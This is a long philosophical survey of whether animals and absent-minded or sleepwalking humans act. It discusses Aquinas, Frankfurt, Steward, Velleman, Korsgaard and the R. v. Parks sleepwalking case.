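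Despite the comparison, the hound differs from a clock, which perceives nothing and so can't be even imperfectly voluntary, as the hound can. The argument also can't depend only on the hound's having received its nature from God, since Aquinas holds that God moves the human will too, without making human acts any less voluntary. It must also depend on the claim about uniform behaviour, which is the weakest part of the answer. De Haan points out that jays, crows and their relatives hide food differently depending on whether a thieving bird is present, and that many animals learn from experience and from each other. He thinks it misleading to say that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing, and prefers to say that the appetite is limited to a range of goods in the animal's environment. He also finds the treatment of Chrysippus's dog far too vague, but still thinks learned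 associations explain such behaviour better than reasoning by elimination does.

Aquinas is firmest in denying that animals have command of any kind. He argues that to command is to direct someone, possibly oneself, to do something, and that directing is an act of reason, which animals lack. Animals do have an impetus to act, which arises naturally as soon as they perceive something as suitable or harmful.

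### Scratching one's beard

People also do things that reason doesn't direct. Near the beginning of the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas discusses someone who moves a foot or scratches his beard while thinking about something else. He distinguishes human acts, which come from a deliberate will, from acts of a human being, which include whatever else a person does. De Haan lists reflexes, pains, perceptions, emotions and sudden memories among the latter. For Aquinas, the beard-scratching isn't a human act either. It has an end, but the end comes from imagination and not from reason. (Modern philosophers use similar absent-minded movements to test definitions of action.)

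This makes the man's scratching resemble the lion's chase more than the hunter's. But the man can reflect, which the lion can't, and this may matter to whether he is responsible. Aquinas says elsewhere that a helmsman who stops steering is responsible for the wreck if he could and should have steered, and that failing to consider something can be voluntary in a similar way. We might therefore blame the man for not paying attention if he scratches a wound his doctor told him to leave alone, but we can't blame a lion for failing to consider whether to chase a stag.

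The driver's habitual braking can count as a human act because, unlike the scratching, it serves an earlier decision, in this case to drive to work. Aquinas says elsewhere that a traveller needn't think about his destination at every step, because the force of his original intention persists.

### Literally voluntary, or voluntary by analogy?

Aquinas describes the animal's share in the voluntary as both "imperfect" and "by likeness", and these descriptions don't obviously fit together. The first suggests that animals have less of what humans have, while the second suggests that they have something else that resembles it, as a portrait resembles a person.

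In the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas distinguishes analogy from metaphor. Calling God a rock is a metaphor. Calling both an animal and its medicine healthy is an analogy, because the word has two related senses, and only the animal has health in itself. "Wise" is also analogical when applied to both God and a human being, but Aquinas thinks both really are wise. So an animal's movement might be voluntary by analogy and still be literally voluntary.

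The lion's movement is called voluntary because of something in the lion, just as a human being is called wise because of their own wisdom. Medicine, by contrast, is called healthy because it produces health in something else. Aquinas defines the voluntary by an inner source and some knowledge of the end, and the lion has both. If its movement were called voluntary only because of some relation to human will, he couldn't use this definition to separate the lion from the falling stone. But the lion's voluntariness differs from the hunter's in more than degree. Adding heat makes a lukewarm bath hot, whereas sharper senses would tell the lion more about the stag without ever giving it the thought that the stag is its goal.

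De Haan extends the idea of an imperfect version much further. On what he calls the standard reading, Aquinas denies that animals have anything like the components of human action and explains their behaviour by instinct. De Haan thinks that Aquinas instead introduces an imperfect, nonrational version of each component, including intention, choice and command. He then divides animal behaviour as Aquinas divides human behaviour, separating mere reactions, such as a sheep fleeing from a wolf, from animal actions, such as wolves hunting in a coordinated pack. One objection is that Aquinas classes the movements of an animal's appetite as passions, which are things an animal undergoes. De Haan replies that an animal action consists of perception and appetite working together, just as a human action requires both reason and will.

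The texts support this reading unevenly. Aquinas says that animals have imperfect enjoyment and an imperfect form of the voluntary, and he allows them intention in a loose sense. But he compares the sheep's preference for one grass to the rising of fire, which does not suggest an imperfect form of choice, and he denies animals any command. De Haan says that he lacks the space to defend his interpretation in detail, and admits that words like "imperfect" are only placeholders until someone explains what the animals' abilities are. His account is more convincing as a proposal about what a follower of Aquinas should now say about wolves than as a description of what Aquinas held.

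Anthony Kenny, in *Aquinas on Mind* (1993), allows that an animal can do one thing in order to do another, but denies that it does so for a reason, because only beings with language can give reasons. Even this credits animals with more than Aquinas does, since Aquinas denies that they know how an act relates to its end. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre argued against Kenny that people must have reasons for acting before they can reflect on them, and he thought that dolphins have reasons too.

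Whether that denial is plausible depends on what it takes to know the relation. De Haan says that animals that learn from rewards become attuned to the connection between what they do and what follows, but don't understand why the action is a good way to get the result. A wolf that cuts off a calf's escape may be sensitive to the fact that this leads to a meal without thinking of it as a means to one. This wolf doesn't obviously fit either of Aquinas's two kinds of knowledge, because it responds to more than the calf but doesn't understand means and ends as the hunter does.

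## Cases for counting undeliberated movement as action

Aquinas decided how far an animal acts by considering what it knows about its goal. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt instead considered what controls a movement while it is happening. His approach has consequences for people who fidget or sleepwalk, as well as for animals.

### The spider on strings

Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, uses Frankfurt's example of a spider to show that movements can look alike but differ in who makes them. A spider walking across a table moves its own legs. If a child ties strings to the legs and works them like a puppet's, they can move in exactly the same way, but the child is moving them. Likewise, a person can raise an arm or have somebody else lift it. Steward adds that we can recognise the difference without knowing whether spiders have anything worth calling a belief or an intention.

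The course notes *Mind and Reality* break Frankfurt's argument into steps. The lives of spiders contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as human lives do. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention can't explain the contrast in their case, and therefore can't explain it in the human case either. Frankfurt concluded that no account of the contrast can rely on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*).

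Frankfurt holds that action is purposive behaviour under an agent's guidance, and that guidance doesn't require constant intervention. He gives the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill at a speed and in a direction that suit him. The driver may touch nothing, but he is guiding the car as long as he is ready and able to intervene. A spider likewise guides its legs if it would adjust them when one slipped. If a child moves its legs with strings, the spider isn't guiding them because it can't correct their movement.

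The causal theory of action, at least in its original form, defines an action by the desire and belief that produced the movement. Frankfurt thought this was a mistake, because someone could be fully involved in the events leading up to a movement and lose all connection with it once it starts. Davidson's unnerved climber is an example, because he isn't controlling his hands as the rope slips.

Defenders of the causal theory have accepted much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of them now require a movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would have opened the same way on a stickier rope, so he didn't let go intentionally. A mental state can also keep affecting a movement while it happens, so Frankfurt's point about timing doesn't refute later versions of the theory. The spider is still a problem for them, but they can credit it with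 simpler states than beliefs and intentions. Steward suggests seeing things, wanting them and trying to get them.

The most doubtful step in Frankfurt's argument is the claim that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. "Locked" means the same thing for a door with a keyhole and a door with a keypad, but explaining how the keypad door locks requires mentioning a code. Similarly, "acting" might mean the same thing for spiders and people but usually involve intentions in people. So if the walking spider acts, intention isn't part of what acting is in general, but it may still be part of how people act.

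Frankfurt also needs to explain what makes guidance the spider's own. The widening of a pupil corrects itself too, so he has to distinguish guidance by an animal from guidance by a mechanism inside it. The phrase "guidance by the whole agent" names this difference without explaining it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews later theories that use guidance to account for passive, automatic and habitual actions, and argues that all the proposed versions have problems. It recommends Elizabeth Anscombe's approach to action, because that approach gives weight to Frankfurt's other claim, that actions and mere movements are inherently different.

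### Fidgeting

People jiggle a foot, fiddle with their jewellery, wander aimlessly up and down a room, and scratch an itch while thinking about something else. Brian O'Shaughnessy introduced the term "sub-intentional" for such acts. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, uses them to argue against the causal theory of action. A person who fidgets doesn't intend to and may not want to, but the movements are due to that person, and some are quite rhythmic and controlled.

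A causal theorist can try to find a desire and a belief behind every fidget. Steward thinks this usually leads to implausible claims about "unconscious" beliefs and about desires for things that the person doesn't want in any ordinary sense. The theorist can instead deny that fidgets are actions. But much of what people and animals do is habitual, spontaneous or absent-minded, and the theorist would then have to deny that much of this is action too.

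Some of her examples are better than others. Someone who scratches an itch plausibly wants relief, whether or not they notice wanting it, so a causal theorist can explain the scratching fairly easily. Jiggling a foot is harder to explain because the jiggler doesn't seem to be trying to get anything. But if the jiggling has no end, it isn't acting in the intermediate sense either, and is at most the person's own doing. Scratching an itch does count as acting in the intermediate sense. Even Aquinas, who denied that absent-minded beard-scratching is a human act, agreed that it has an end.

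People usually stop jiggling a foot when asked, but nobody can stop their pupils from widening on request. This is one reason to disagree with a critic who might object that the jiggling simply happens, like a heartbeat. The test isn't decisive, since people can also hold their breath on request, and few would call ordinary breathing an action. It shows that the jiggler could take control, but Steward needs the stronger claim that the jiggler is already in control.

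### Settling what the body does

Steward starts her account of action from what she calls the agency scheme, rather than from a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. She believes that human beings use this way of thinking from the first months of life, treating some of the things around them as sources of their own motion, with a point of view, wants, perceptions and a body that they control. A clock or a phone doesn't "have" a body in this sense. Steward argues that causal theorists who define action as a kind of bodily movement therefore already rely on the concept of an agent, which they claim to be explaining.

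In this scheme, no desire or decision is enough to produce an action. Someone who has firmly resolved to get out of bed still has to do it, and may not. The agent has what philosophers call a two-way power, a power to do something or not to do it. The agent settles what happens to its body by using this power, and does so only when it acts.

This is why Steward thinks agency requires indeterminism. Determinism is the thesis that the facts about any given time, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens afterwards. If it is true, the past had settled every movement of a stalking cat before the cat was born, leaving nothing for the cat to settle. Steward concludes that an event can't be an action if earlier events and the laws of nature made it inevitable. Many philosophers have argued that determinism would rule out free will or moral responsibility, but Steward thinks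 it would rule out acting at all, in cats as well as people.

Steward thinks instinctive behaviour can be action, because she requires only that every action have some description under which the agent could have refrained from it. A bored cat that has just spotted a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it, but it can take one route or another, go faster or slower, and stop more or less often to reassess. A parent who can't help running into a burning house to save her children can still go in by the front door or the back. This leaves more room for instinct than Müller's reading of Aristotle, on which behaviour that comes from an impulse shared by the whole species isn't voluntary. Steward is less inclined to count a paramecium, a single-celled organism, as an agent if the temperature and acidity of the water fix all its movements.

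### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists about agency think that agents could exist in a deterministic world. They can accept that the cat settles which way it goes without accepting that this requires an open future. The past may have fixed the cat's route, but only through the cat's seeing a gap in the hedge and wanting to stay hidden. If the mouse had been somewhere else, the cat would have gone another way. On this view, the cat settles its route because the route depends on its own perceiving, wanting and guiding. Removing determinism would make the route harder to predict, but wouldn't obviously make the route any more the cat's own. Steward recognises that what an agent settles must be neither determined nor a matter of chance, and says philosophers still have much to explain about how that is possible.

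Opponents have accused Steward of begging the question by adopting an account of action that excludes determinism. She replies that they beg it just as much by adopting the causal theory, and that her account is closer to how people actually think. Her evidence includes how easily people understand weakness of will, and experiments by Shaun Nichols suggesting that people think agents, but not inanimate objects, can do otherwise. She describes the experimental evidence as limited. Even much stronger evidence of this kind would only show how people think. Steward argues that this way of thinking probably evolved because it is useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that agents really have two-way powers. Daniel Dennett's work suggests another explanation, which is that treating something as an agent is useful whenever it lets us predict behaviour that we couldn't in practice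 predict from physics, and this could be true of a cat in a deterministic world.

Frankfurt gave compatibilists a different kind of argument in 1969. In one version, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. A neurosurgeon called Cosser, who also wants Ridley dead, has put a device in Gunnar's brain that will give him an irresistible desire to shoot if he wavers. Gunnar doesn't waver, so Cosser never uses it. Gunnar seems responsible for the shooting even though he would have shot Ridley in any case. Steward answers that if Cosser had intervened, the shooting would not have been Gunnar's action, because Cosser would have controlled it. Gunnar could therefore have avoided *acting*, even if he couldn't have avoided shooting Ridley. Ezio Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's example also fails if we understand action as Frankfurt later did, in terms of guidance, so Frankfurt can't hold both views.

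Another objection to Steward is that physicists might discover that determinism is true, and it would be absurd to conclude from this that nobody had ever done anything. Steward replies that determinism is a claim about all facts, including those about speeches and stock market crashes, and that physicists have no special authority over whether the laws of physics determine these. But she also says that if physicists proved determinism beyond doubt, she would withdraw her claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. This weakens her position, because she, like compatibilists, is then more confident that there are agents than that agency requires indeterminism.

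Steward has another argument about what makes guidance belong to the whole animal. When she types a paragraph, her fingers must reach the right keys, her eyes must stay on the screen, she must keep her balance, and her thoughts must reach her hands in the right order. We could trace each of these events to earlier events in her nerves and muscles, but it would still look like an enormous coincidence that they all happened together. Steward thinks we can explain this only by mentioning the animal that coordinates them. This is a good reason to explain some movements by the whole animal, but not to believe in indeterminism, since a deterministic system could also coordinate its parts.

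### Cognitive and motor systems working together

Hyman uses coordination to explain human action without appealing to two-way powers. His definition of acting as causing a change applies to hearts and bone marrow as well as to people, so he needs to say which changes in a human body the person causes. As Bianchi (2025) explains in *On Action and Integration*, Hyman's answer is that a human being as a whole acts only when a change results from the integrated operation of cognitive and motor systems. These systems are integrated when they interact in a way whose function is to serve the organism's ends. When someone walks, perception and memory work together with the systems that move the legs. A heartbeat doesn't depend on this kind of integration, so the person isn't its agent.

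The account doesn't mention intention because Hyman thinks many human actions are unintended. His examples include ducking to avoid a blow, shifting one's weight to keep one's balance, crying out in pain, verbal tics and talking in one's sleep. He also discusses how a spider's sensory and motor systems work together when it spins webs and catches prey. Neither a spider nor a person has an inner part that does the acting. Hyman describes a human being as a highly integrated colony of cells and thinks individual agency is always really collective.

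Bianchi objects that the motor system doesn't seem to be involved at all in some mental actions, such as doing complicated sums, imagining a sunset, or inferring that a philosopher's theory of justice is false. Hyman could reply that the motor system is active in far more thinking than one would expect. It responds when people look at a hammer or read the word "leg", and patients with Parkinson's disease are generally slower at both making and imagining movements. Bianchi answers that this activity may be only a by-product of thinking. Patients with apraxia, who have difficulty planning movements and using objects, don't necessarily have trouble understanding concepts, and no particular movement corresponds to a concept like justice. Experiments showing that the motor system contributes to some thoughts can't establish that every mental action needs it.

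If Hyman dropped the motor system from his account of mental action, the account would include too much. The cognitive system combines the colour and shape of an apple into a single perception, and nobody thinks of this as something they do. If a friend's remark upsets you, your cognitive system helps produce the feeling, but your friend upset you and you were passive. Bianchi adds that even Hyman's original account wrongly makes people the agents of a fear response, since seeing a snake triggers both cognitive and motor processes.

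Bianchi therefore proposes that human action depends on a particular kind of integration, which the executive system provides. The executive system is a collection of processes that hold information in working memory, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. When someone scans the trees for a robin, for example, these processes keep an image of a robin in mind, direct the eyes and screen out irrelevant noises. They do much the same for someone doing a sum, so this proposal accounts for mental action better than Hyman's.

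The proposal less obviously fits the examples that made Hyman's account attractive. Many executive processes are unconscious, so a person could use them to duck or adjust their posture without attending to it. But a verbal tic looks more like a failure to suppress something than an exercise of control, and the executive system may do very little when somebody talks in their sleep. If so, Bianchi's explanation of mental action conflicts with Hyman's claim that people who talk in their sleep are acting.

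### A killing during sleep

Criminal courts have to make similar choices, because a defendant is normally guilty of a crime only if they performed a voluntary act. Section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep but allows habitual movements to count as voluntary. A driver who brakes from habit therefore performs a voluntary act, even without deliberating.

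Sleepwalking can be much more complicated than braking, as in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992). On the night of 23 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old who lived in Ontario, fell asleep on his couch. According to his lawyer Edwardh (2004), in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*, he got up several hours later, put on his shoes and jacket, left the front door open, which he never did, and drove to his parents-in-law's home. The 23-kilometre drive was mostly by highway and usually took ten to fifteen minutes. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people.

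Parks had an excellent relationship with his parents-in-law. He had been under great stress after gambling, stealing about $30,000 from his employer and losing his job. Several of his relatives had sleep disorders. Five doctors testified for the defence and agreed that he had been sleepwalking. The court heard that sleepwalkers can't carry out plans they made while awake, and that Parks would not have understood what he was doing or been able to stop. The prosecution called no experts. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder.

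By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, the main dispute was about what had caused Parks's automatism, the legal term for unconscious, involuntary behaviour. If the cause was a disease of the mind, the proper verdict was not guilty by reason of insanity, which could have led to his detention. The judges unanimously upheld the full acquittal because nothing in the evidence pointed to such a disease. Justice La Forest wrote that automatism isn't strictly a defence, since the prosecution always has to prove that the accused acted voluntarily. The judges accepted that different medical evidence might lead to a different result. The English Court of Appeal had already classified sleepwalking as a disease of the mind in *R. v. Burgess* (1991), in which a man fell asleep watching a video with a friend and hit her with the video recorder. Canadian law has since become less favourable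 to defendants like Parks. According to *R. v. Luedecke (J.)*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision requires judges to start from the assumption that a disease of the mind caused the automatism.

Grant and Spitz (1993), in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, criticise the Chief Justice for hardly discussing what Parks did. Parks drove to a particular house rather than lashing out at random, and they ask what directed the drive if his mind didn't. Frankfurt's account makes this question more pressing, because a moving car soon leaves its lane unless something corrects its course, so something must have guided Parks's car for most of the journey. If guidance were enough for a voluntary act, he would have driven there voluntarily, and the verdict would be hard to defend.

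One could reply that part of Parks was guiding the car and that Parks himself wasn't. One of the doctors, the neurologist and psychiatrist Frank Ervin, gave supporting evidence. He said that the cortex is effectively in a coma during that deep stage of sleep, and that the structures still working are older ones, which in "lower animals" control movement and responses to stimuli. But if such structures allow a spider to guide its own legs, it isn't clear why they didn't allow Parks to guide his own car. The best answer is probably that a spider has little else, so the whole spider is acting when its sensory and motor systems work together, whereas the systems Parks used for thought and understanding were not taking part. Anyone who gives this answer is no longer relying on guidance alone, however, because they are also specifying which systems have to do the guiding in a human being.

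It is simpler to say that Parks acted, but not voluntarily. Hyman would presumably agree, since he thinks that people act when they talk in their sleep. The legal definitions also allow this. The Chief Justice quoted the English judge Lord Denning, who described as involuntary both what the muscles do without any control by the mind, such as a spasm, and what a person does without being conscious of doing it. Parks's drive was nothing like a spasm, so it was involuntary because he wasn't conscious of it. Grant and Spitz quote an earlier Canadian judgment that describes a person in a state of automatism as "capable of action". Aristotle's conditions also imply that Parks acted, but not voluntarily, because the movement had its source in him but he wasn't aware of whom he was attacking.

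The habitual driver may not be thinking about his braking either, but he is awake, and he can take his foot off the brake if a police officer waves him through the red light. According to the medical evidence, Parks couldn't have stopped what he was doing. He could apparently keep a car on the road, but he couldn't have turned back on realising where he was going.

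## Arguments that acting in the full sense takes reflection

Kenneth Parks kept his car on the road without knowing what he was doing, so a human body can guide itself skilfully while something important to acting is missing. Several philosophers think something important is also missing when a cat stalks a bird, and sometimes when an awake adult acts on impulse. They disagree about what is missing, but on the best-known accounts it isn't deliberation.

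### The wanton

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures with minds. He thought that only humans seem to have desires about their desires, while members of some other species also appear to have desires, make choices and even deliberate. A man may want his desire to concentrate on his work, and not his desire for a nap, to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone their will, and wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. Someone can want to have a desire without having a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

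Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has desires but no second-order volitions. He counts all animals with desires and all very young children as wantons, and adds that adults can be more or less wanton. He compares two drug addicts who both give in to an irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and fights it every time. He sides with his desire to stay off the drug, so when he takes it, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other addict, a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on.

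Frankfurt uses this contrast to explain free will. He thinks people have free will when they are free to have the will they want, which presupposes that they care which of their desires moves them. Wantons don't care, so the freedom of their wills can't be a problem for them. Frankfurt counts it in his account's favor that it explains why people don't credit animals with free will. On Roderick Chisholm's rival account, a free agent starts a new chain of causes. Frankfurt objects that this gives us no reason to think a man starts one when he moves his hand but a rabbit doesn't when it moves its leg. However, he describes wantons as acting throughout the paper.

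Deliberation plays a small part in these arguments. The wanton addict can deliberate at length about how to get the drug, while someone who is naturally kind, and wants to be, has the will they want without forethought. If acting in the full sense means acting from deliberation, the addict can do it and the spontaneously kind person can't. The reverse is true if it means acting on a motive one endorses.

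It isn't obvious why second-order volitions should have this authority, since they are only further desires, and Frankfurt allows that people can form them capriciously. Ferrero points out that the addict who hates his craving might have a third-order desire not to be moved by that hatred, and there seems to be no principled place to stop. In 1971 Frankfurt answered that once a person commits decisively, no further question remains. He later said it was enough for the person to be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning they have no active interest in changing it. David Velleman and Michael Bratman object that a depressed or bored person may have no interest in changing anything, without identifying with their motives.

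### Catching a glass

Velleman thinks that full-blooded action needs a certain kind of higher-order motive. In an example from "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), the narrator meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke sharper and sharper replies, and the two part in anger. The narrator realises only later that he had come ready to end the friendship, and that this was why his replies were so sharp. His desires and beliefs caused his behaviour and made sense of it, as the causal theory requires, but he might still say that his resentment was speaking, not he.

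The blog post *Velleman on Action and Knowledge* (2008) discusses another example, which Velleman takes from Freud. The president of the lower house of the Austrian parliament opened a session by declaring it closed. A wish to be done with the session would help explain what he said, but he didn't mean to say it. Velleman calls such behaviour mere activity, in contrast to full-blooded action.

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that a full-blooded action consists of some behaviour and the further activity of consciously controlling it, which mere activity lacks. He compares this to a company, where some people do the work and others manage it. Suppose a child knocks a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you have fully realised that it is falling. Now suppose an older child calls "Here, catch!" and throws you a glass, and you catch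 it on purpose. Both catches have a goal, and in both your eyes steer your hand, so Velleman concludes that the reflex catch differs in lacking your conscious direction.

If controlling one's behaviour were itself an action in the full sense, it would need controlling too, and so on without end. Velleman therefore treats it as something people do only in the weaker sense in which they make a reflex catch. He thinks this activity has its own aim, whatever else the agent is trying to achieve, and he explains this by comparing action with belief. You can imagine that it is raining without caring whether it is, but believing it means accepting it with the aim of getting the truth right. Someone without that aim wouldn't count as believing it at all. Similarly, Velleman suggests, anyone who acts in the full sense aims at conscious control of what they do. He explains this control as a kind of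 knowledge that guides behaviour and doesn't depend on observing it.

Ferrero describes the same idea as a motive to do what makes sense to oneself. Someone who flips a switch wants light, and that desire gains force because flipping the switch makes more sense to them than the alternatives. If a cat has no interest in making sense of itself, its stalking is mere activity by this standard. Velleman aims to describe the paradigm case of action, and he accepts that people also use the word "action" for partial or imperfect exercises of agency. Replying to critics in *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) adds that an agent can act out of a motive without acting for any reason, because being moved by something isn't the same as treating it as a justification.

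The example of the glass is more informative about people than about cats. Your reflex catch seems to lack something because it was over before you could take control in your usual way. A cat that crouches, waits and picks its moment has time to use its own usual kind of control. It may not understand what it is doing, but comparing two human catches can't show that its control is therefore a lesser form. Velleman says he concentrates on full-blooded action because a capacity reveals its nature only when someone exercises it fully. This assumes that the cat and the person have the same capacity and that the cat exercises it less fully, which is part of the dispute.

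In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby argues that Velleman creates the problem he is trying to solve. She thinks the agent seems to be missing only because the standard causal theory describes an action as a chain of states and events. Someone who raises an arm exercises a capacity to raise it at will, so an account that begins with this capacity already includes the agent and needs no addition. In *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, McAdam (2007) argues that if the causal theory leaves out the agent, it does so even when somebody reaches for food. Bears and giraffes can also start and control their own movements, and reflection can affect what people do only because people have this power too. McAdam gives a good reason to deny that reflection is what makes a movement somebody's own. Velleman could accept this and still say that reflection distinguishes a considered break with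 a friend from an outburst.

### Choosing a principle

Christine Korsgaard also starts from what makes an action somebody's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she thinks an action must come from the whole person, not from a part of them, such as an especially strong desire. For this, a person needs something like a political constitution, a set of procedures for producing actions. Korsgaard distinguishes an act, such as setting the table, from an action, such as setting the table to be ready before the guests arrive. A principle connects the act to its end, and this principle must be universal in form, for example "always set the table before the guests arrive".

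In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard holds that animals also act on principles, which are their instincts. A cat sees a bird as something to chase, and its instincts determine how it responds. She allows that an intelligent animal can extend what its instincts prompt it to do by learning from experience. Humans differ because they are aware of what inclines them to act. Someone who wants to shout at a colleague can notice that he feels insulted and ask whether that is a reason to shout. Korsgaard thinks that once we can ask such questions, instinct can no longer settle what we do, so we have to choose our own principles.

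So for Korsgaard, as for Frankfurt, the cat acts. But she would have to disagree with Frankfurt's claim that the wanton addict is no different from an animal in his lack of concern about his will. On her view, instincts guide an animal as principles should guide a human being, but an adult who never considers what to act on has nothing to guide him in place of the principles he hasn't chosen.

A person who can question an inclination doesn't obviously have to choose whether to act on it. The driver could ask whether a red light is a reason to stop, but on most days he brakes without asking. Korsgaard could say that he is acting on a principle he adopted when he learned to drive and has never given up. This reply is reasonable, but it means that he needn't choose the principle at the time he acts, and that habit may determine much of what he does, as instinct determines what the cat does.

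The encyclopedia raises a related difficulty for Korsgaard's claim that we have to meet the standards for action because anything we do will be an action. People are likely to accept this claim only if "action" means very little, but her own notion of action requires a universal principle.

### Denying that animals act

In "Why Animals Can't Act" (2009), Ralf Stoecker rejects even the minimal claim that cats act. Frankfurt, Velleman and Korsgaard each describe something that animals lack, but none of them has to conclude that animals don't act.

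Steward quotes Robert Brandom's view that rational beings are those who ought to have reasons for what they do. On a strict view of acting, only beings of this kind act, so if animals aren't among them, animals don't act. Steward largely accepts that animals aren't subject to this demand for reasons. We can train a dog, but arguably we can't get it to see that there is a better way to do something. We might say that a blackbird ought to choose a stronger branch, but we mean only that its nest will otherwise fall.

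It is much harder to accept that only beings of this kind act. Steward thinks that a cow might run at a dog because she wants to protect her young. If so, Velleman's distinction gives us a way to describe what she does. The cow acts out of a motive, even if she doesn't treat the danger to her calf as a justification. Someone who agrees with Stoecker has to explain why being moved in this way isn't enough for acting, and has to say the same about toddlers, whom nobody expects to justify themselves. (Davidson's view that belief requires language leads to the same conclusion by another route.)

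### If acting always needed deliberating

Some people would say more simply that to act for a reason is to act on the result of deliberation. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the similar view that doing something intelligently means first thinking about how to do it. Ryle replied that people can also think intelligently or stupidly, so on this view they would have to think before they thought, and could never begin. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder develop this argument as it applies to acting for reasons in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012).

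Suppose a woman with two job offers sits down on Sunday to think about them because one expires on Monday. If acting for a reason always requires deliberating first, she must already have deliberated about whether to sit down and think. She would have needed a reason for that deliberation too, and so another deliberation before it, and so on without end, so she could never start. Since people do deliberate for reasons, some of what they do for reasons can't come from deliberation.

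The woman thinks about the offers on Sunday because of the deadline, and she looks up rents in both cities because the salaries mean little without them. Her example counts against trying to stop the regress by saying that deliberation simply starts and isn't something people do for reasons. If none of her thinking responded to reasons, it would be hard to see how it could make her final choice respond to them. Ryle raised a parallel difficulty for the old theory that acts of will make movements voluntary. Ferrero reports that if acts of will are themselves intentional, they require further acts of will, and if they are mere happenings, it is unclear how a happening and a movement could together make up an intentional action.

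A better requirement is that the agent be *able* to deliberate. The woman can have this ability on Sunday without having used it beforehand, so there is no regress. The regress argument therefore shows that beings who deliberate can act for reasons without deliberating every time, but it leaves open whether beings who never deliberate can act for reasons.

Arpaly and Schroeder think deliberation makes us better at responding to reasons, which we can already do to some extent without it. If they are right, a creature that can't deliberate might still have the more basic ability. But the regress doesn't prove that it does, because it might be impossible to have either ability without the other. Someone can judge that one building is older than another without thinking about which is younger, but nobody can have the idea of being older without also having the idea of being younger. A sceptic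 about animals can say that responding to reasons depends in the same way on being able to deliberate.

Frankfurt, Velleman and Korsgaard don't require deliberation before every action, so the regress argument doesn't refute them either.

### Chess players and frisbees

Skilled people provide more familiar examples of acting well without deliberating. Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts at their best respond to the situation without thinking about what to do. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own. Dreyfus also liked the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base but could still make difficult plays that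 gave him no time to think.

Dreyfus used such cases against John McDowell, who holds that our conceptual abilities are at work in everything we perceive and do. McDowell replied in 2007 that he had never claimed that experts stand back and reflect. His example is a person who sees a frisbee flying towards them and catches it on the spur of the moment. McDowell thinks this person is putting into practice a concept of what they are doing, namely catching this, even if they don't think about how to do it. In his view, a dog that catches a frisbee has no such concept.

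The chess test involved one player, and it shows at most that playing well doesn't need the kind of attention that addition needs. Kaplan was presumably still aware that he was playing chess and trying to win. Similarly, Knoblauch knew that he was throwing to first base, and thinking interfered with *how* he threw. Velleman makes this distinction in a footnote to his discussion of the glass, where he says that you can leave the details of a catch to your reflexes as long as you control *whether* you catch it.

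So Dreyfus has reasonable evidence that experts don't need to supervise their own movements, but this is compatible with McDowell's claim about the performance as a whole. McDowell's claim is harder to test. If the person in the park can say afterwards, "I was catching a frisbee", they might have been using the concept during the catch, or they might have applied it only when someone asked.

Peter Railton's "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" (2009) offers a way to accept much of what both say. Railton thinks people can respond to reasons fluently, without first judging them to be reasons. A good conversationalist notices that a subject is painful to someone and moves on without deciding to. Deliberation depends on the same kind of competence, because someone deliberating has to notice what matters and when to stop, and can't deliberate about all of that too. This makes it easier to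 understand how deliberation can ever begin. But fluent people can also deliberate, so their skills don't settle whether the cat acts in the full sense.

### More of the same, or a different form of life

Ranking actions by level, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, leaves open whether reaching a higher level changes what was already there at the lower ones (the transformative picture) or leaves it unchanged (the additive picture). The word "full" can nevertheless suggest that the job-seeker has more of something the cat also has.

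The best argument for a difference of degree is that the abilities involved seem to come in degrees. Steward mentions crows that solve quite complex puzzles to release a tool, which they use to get food they can see but can't otherwise reach. Human adults often act on impulse, and even Frankfurt calls them more or less wanton. McAdam's point that we share a basic power of self-movement with other animals also fits this view, since reflection would then be an addition to that shared power.

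The case is stronger because children become able to reflect on their reasons gradually. Strawson observes in "Freedom and Resentment" that parents can neither simply manage a young child nor treat it as fully responsible, so they adopt a compromise between the two that shifts as the child grows up. In his words, "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances."

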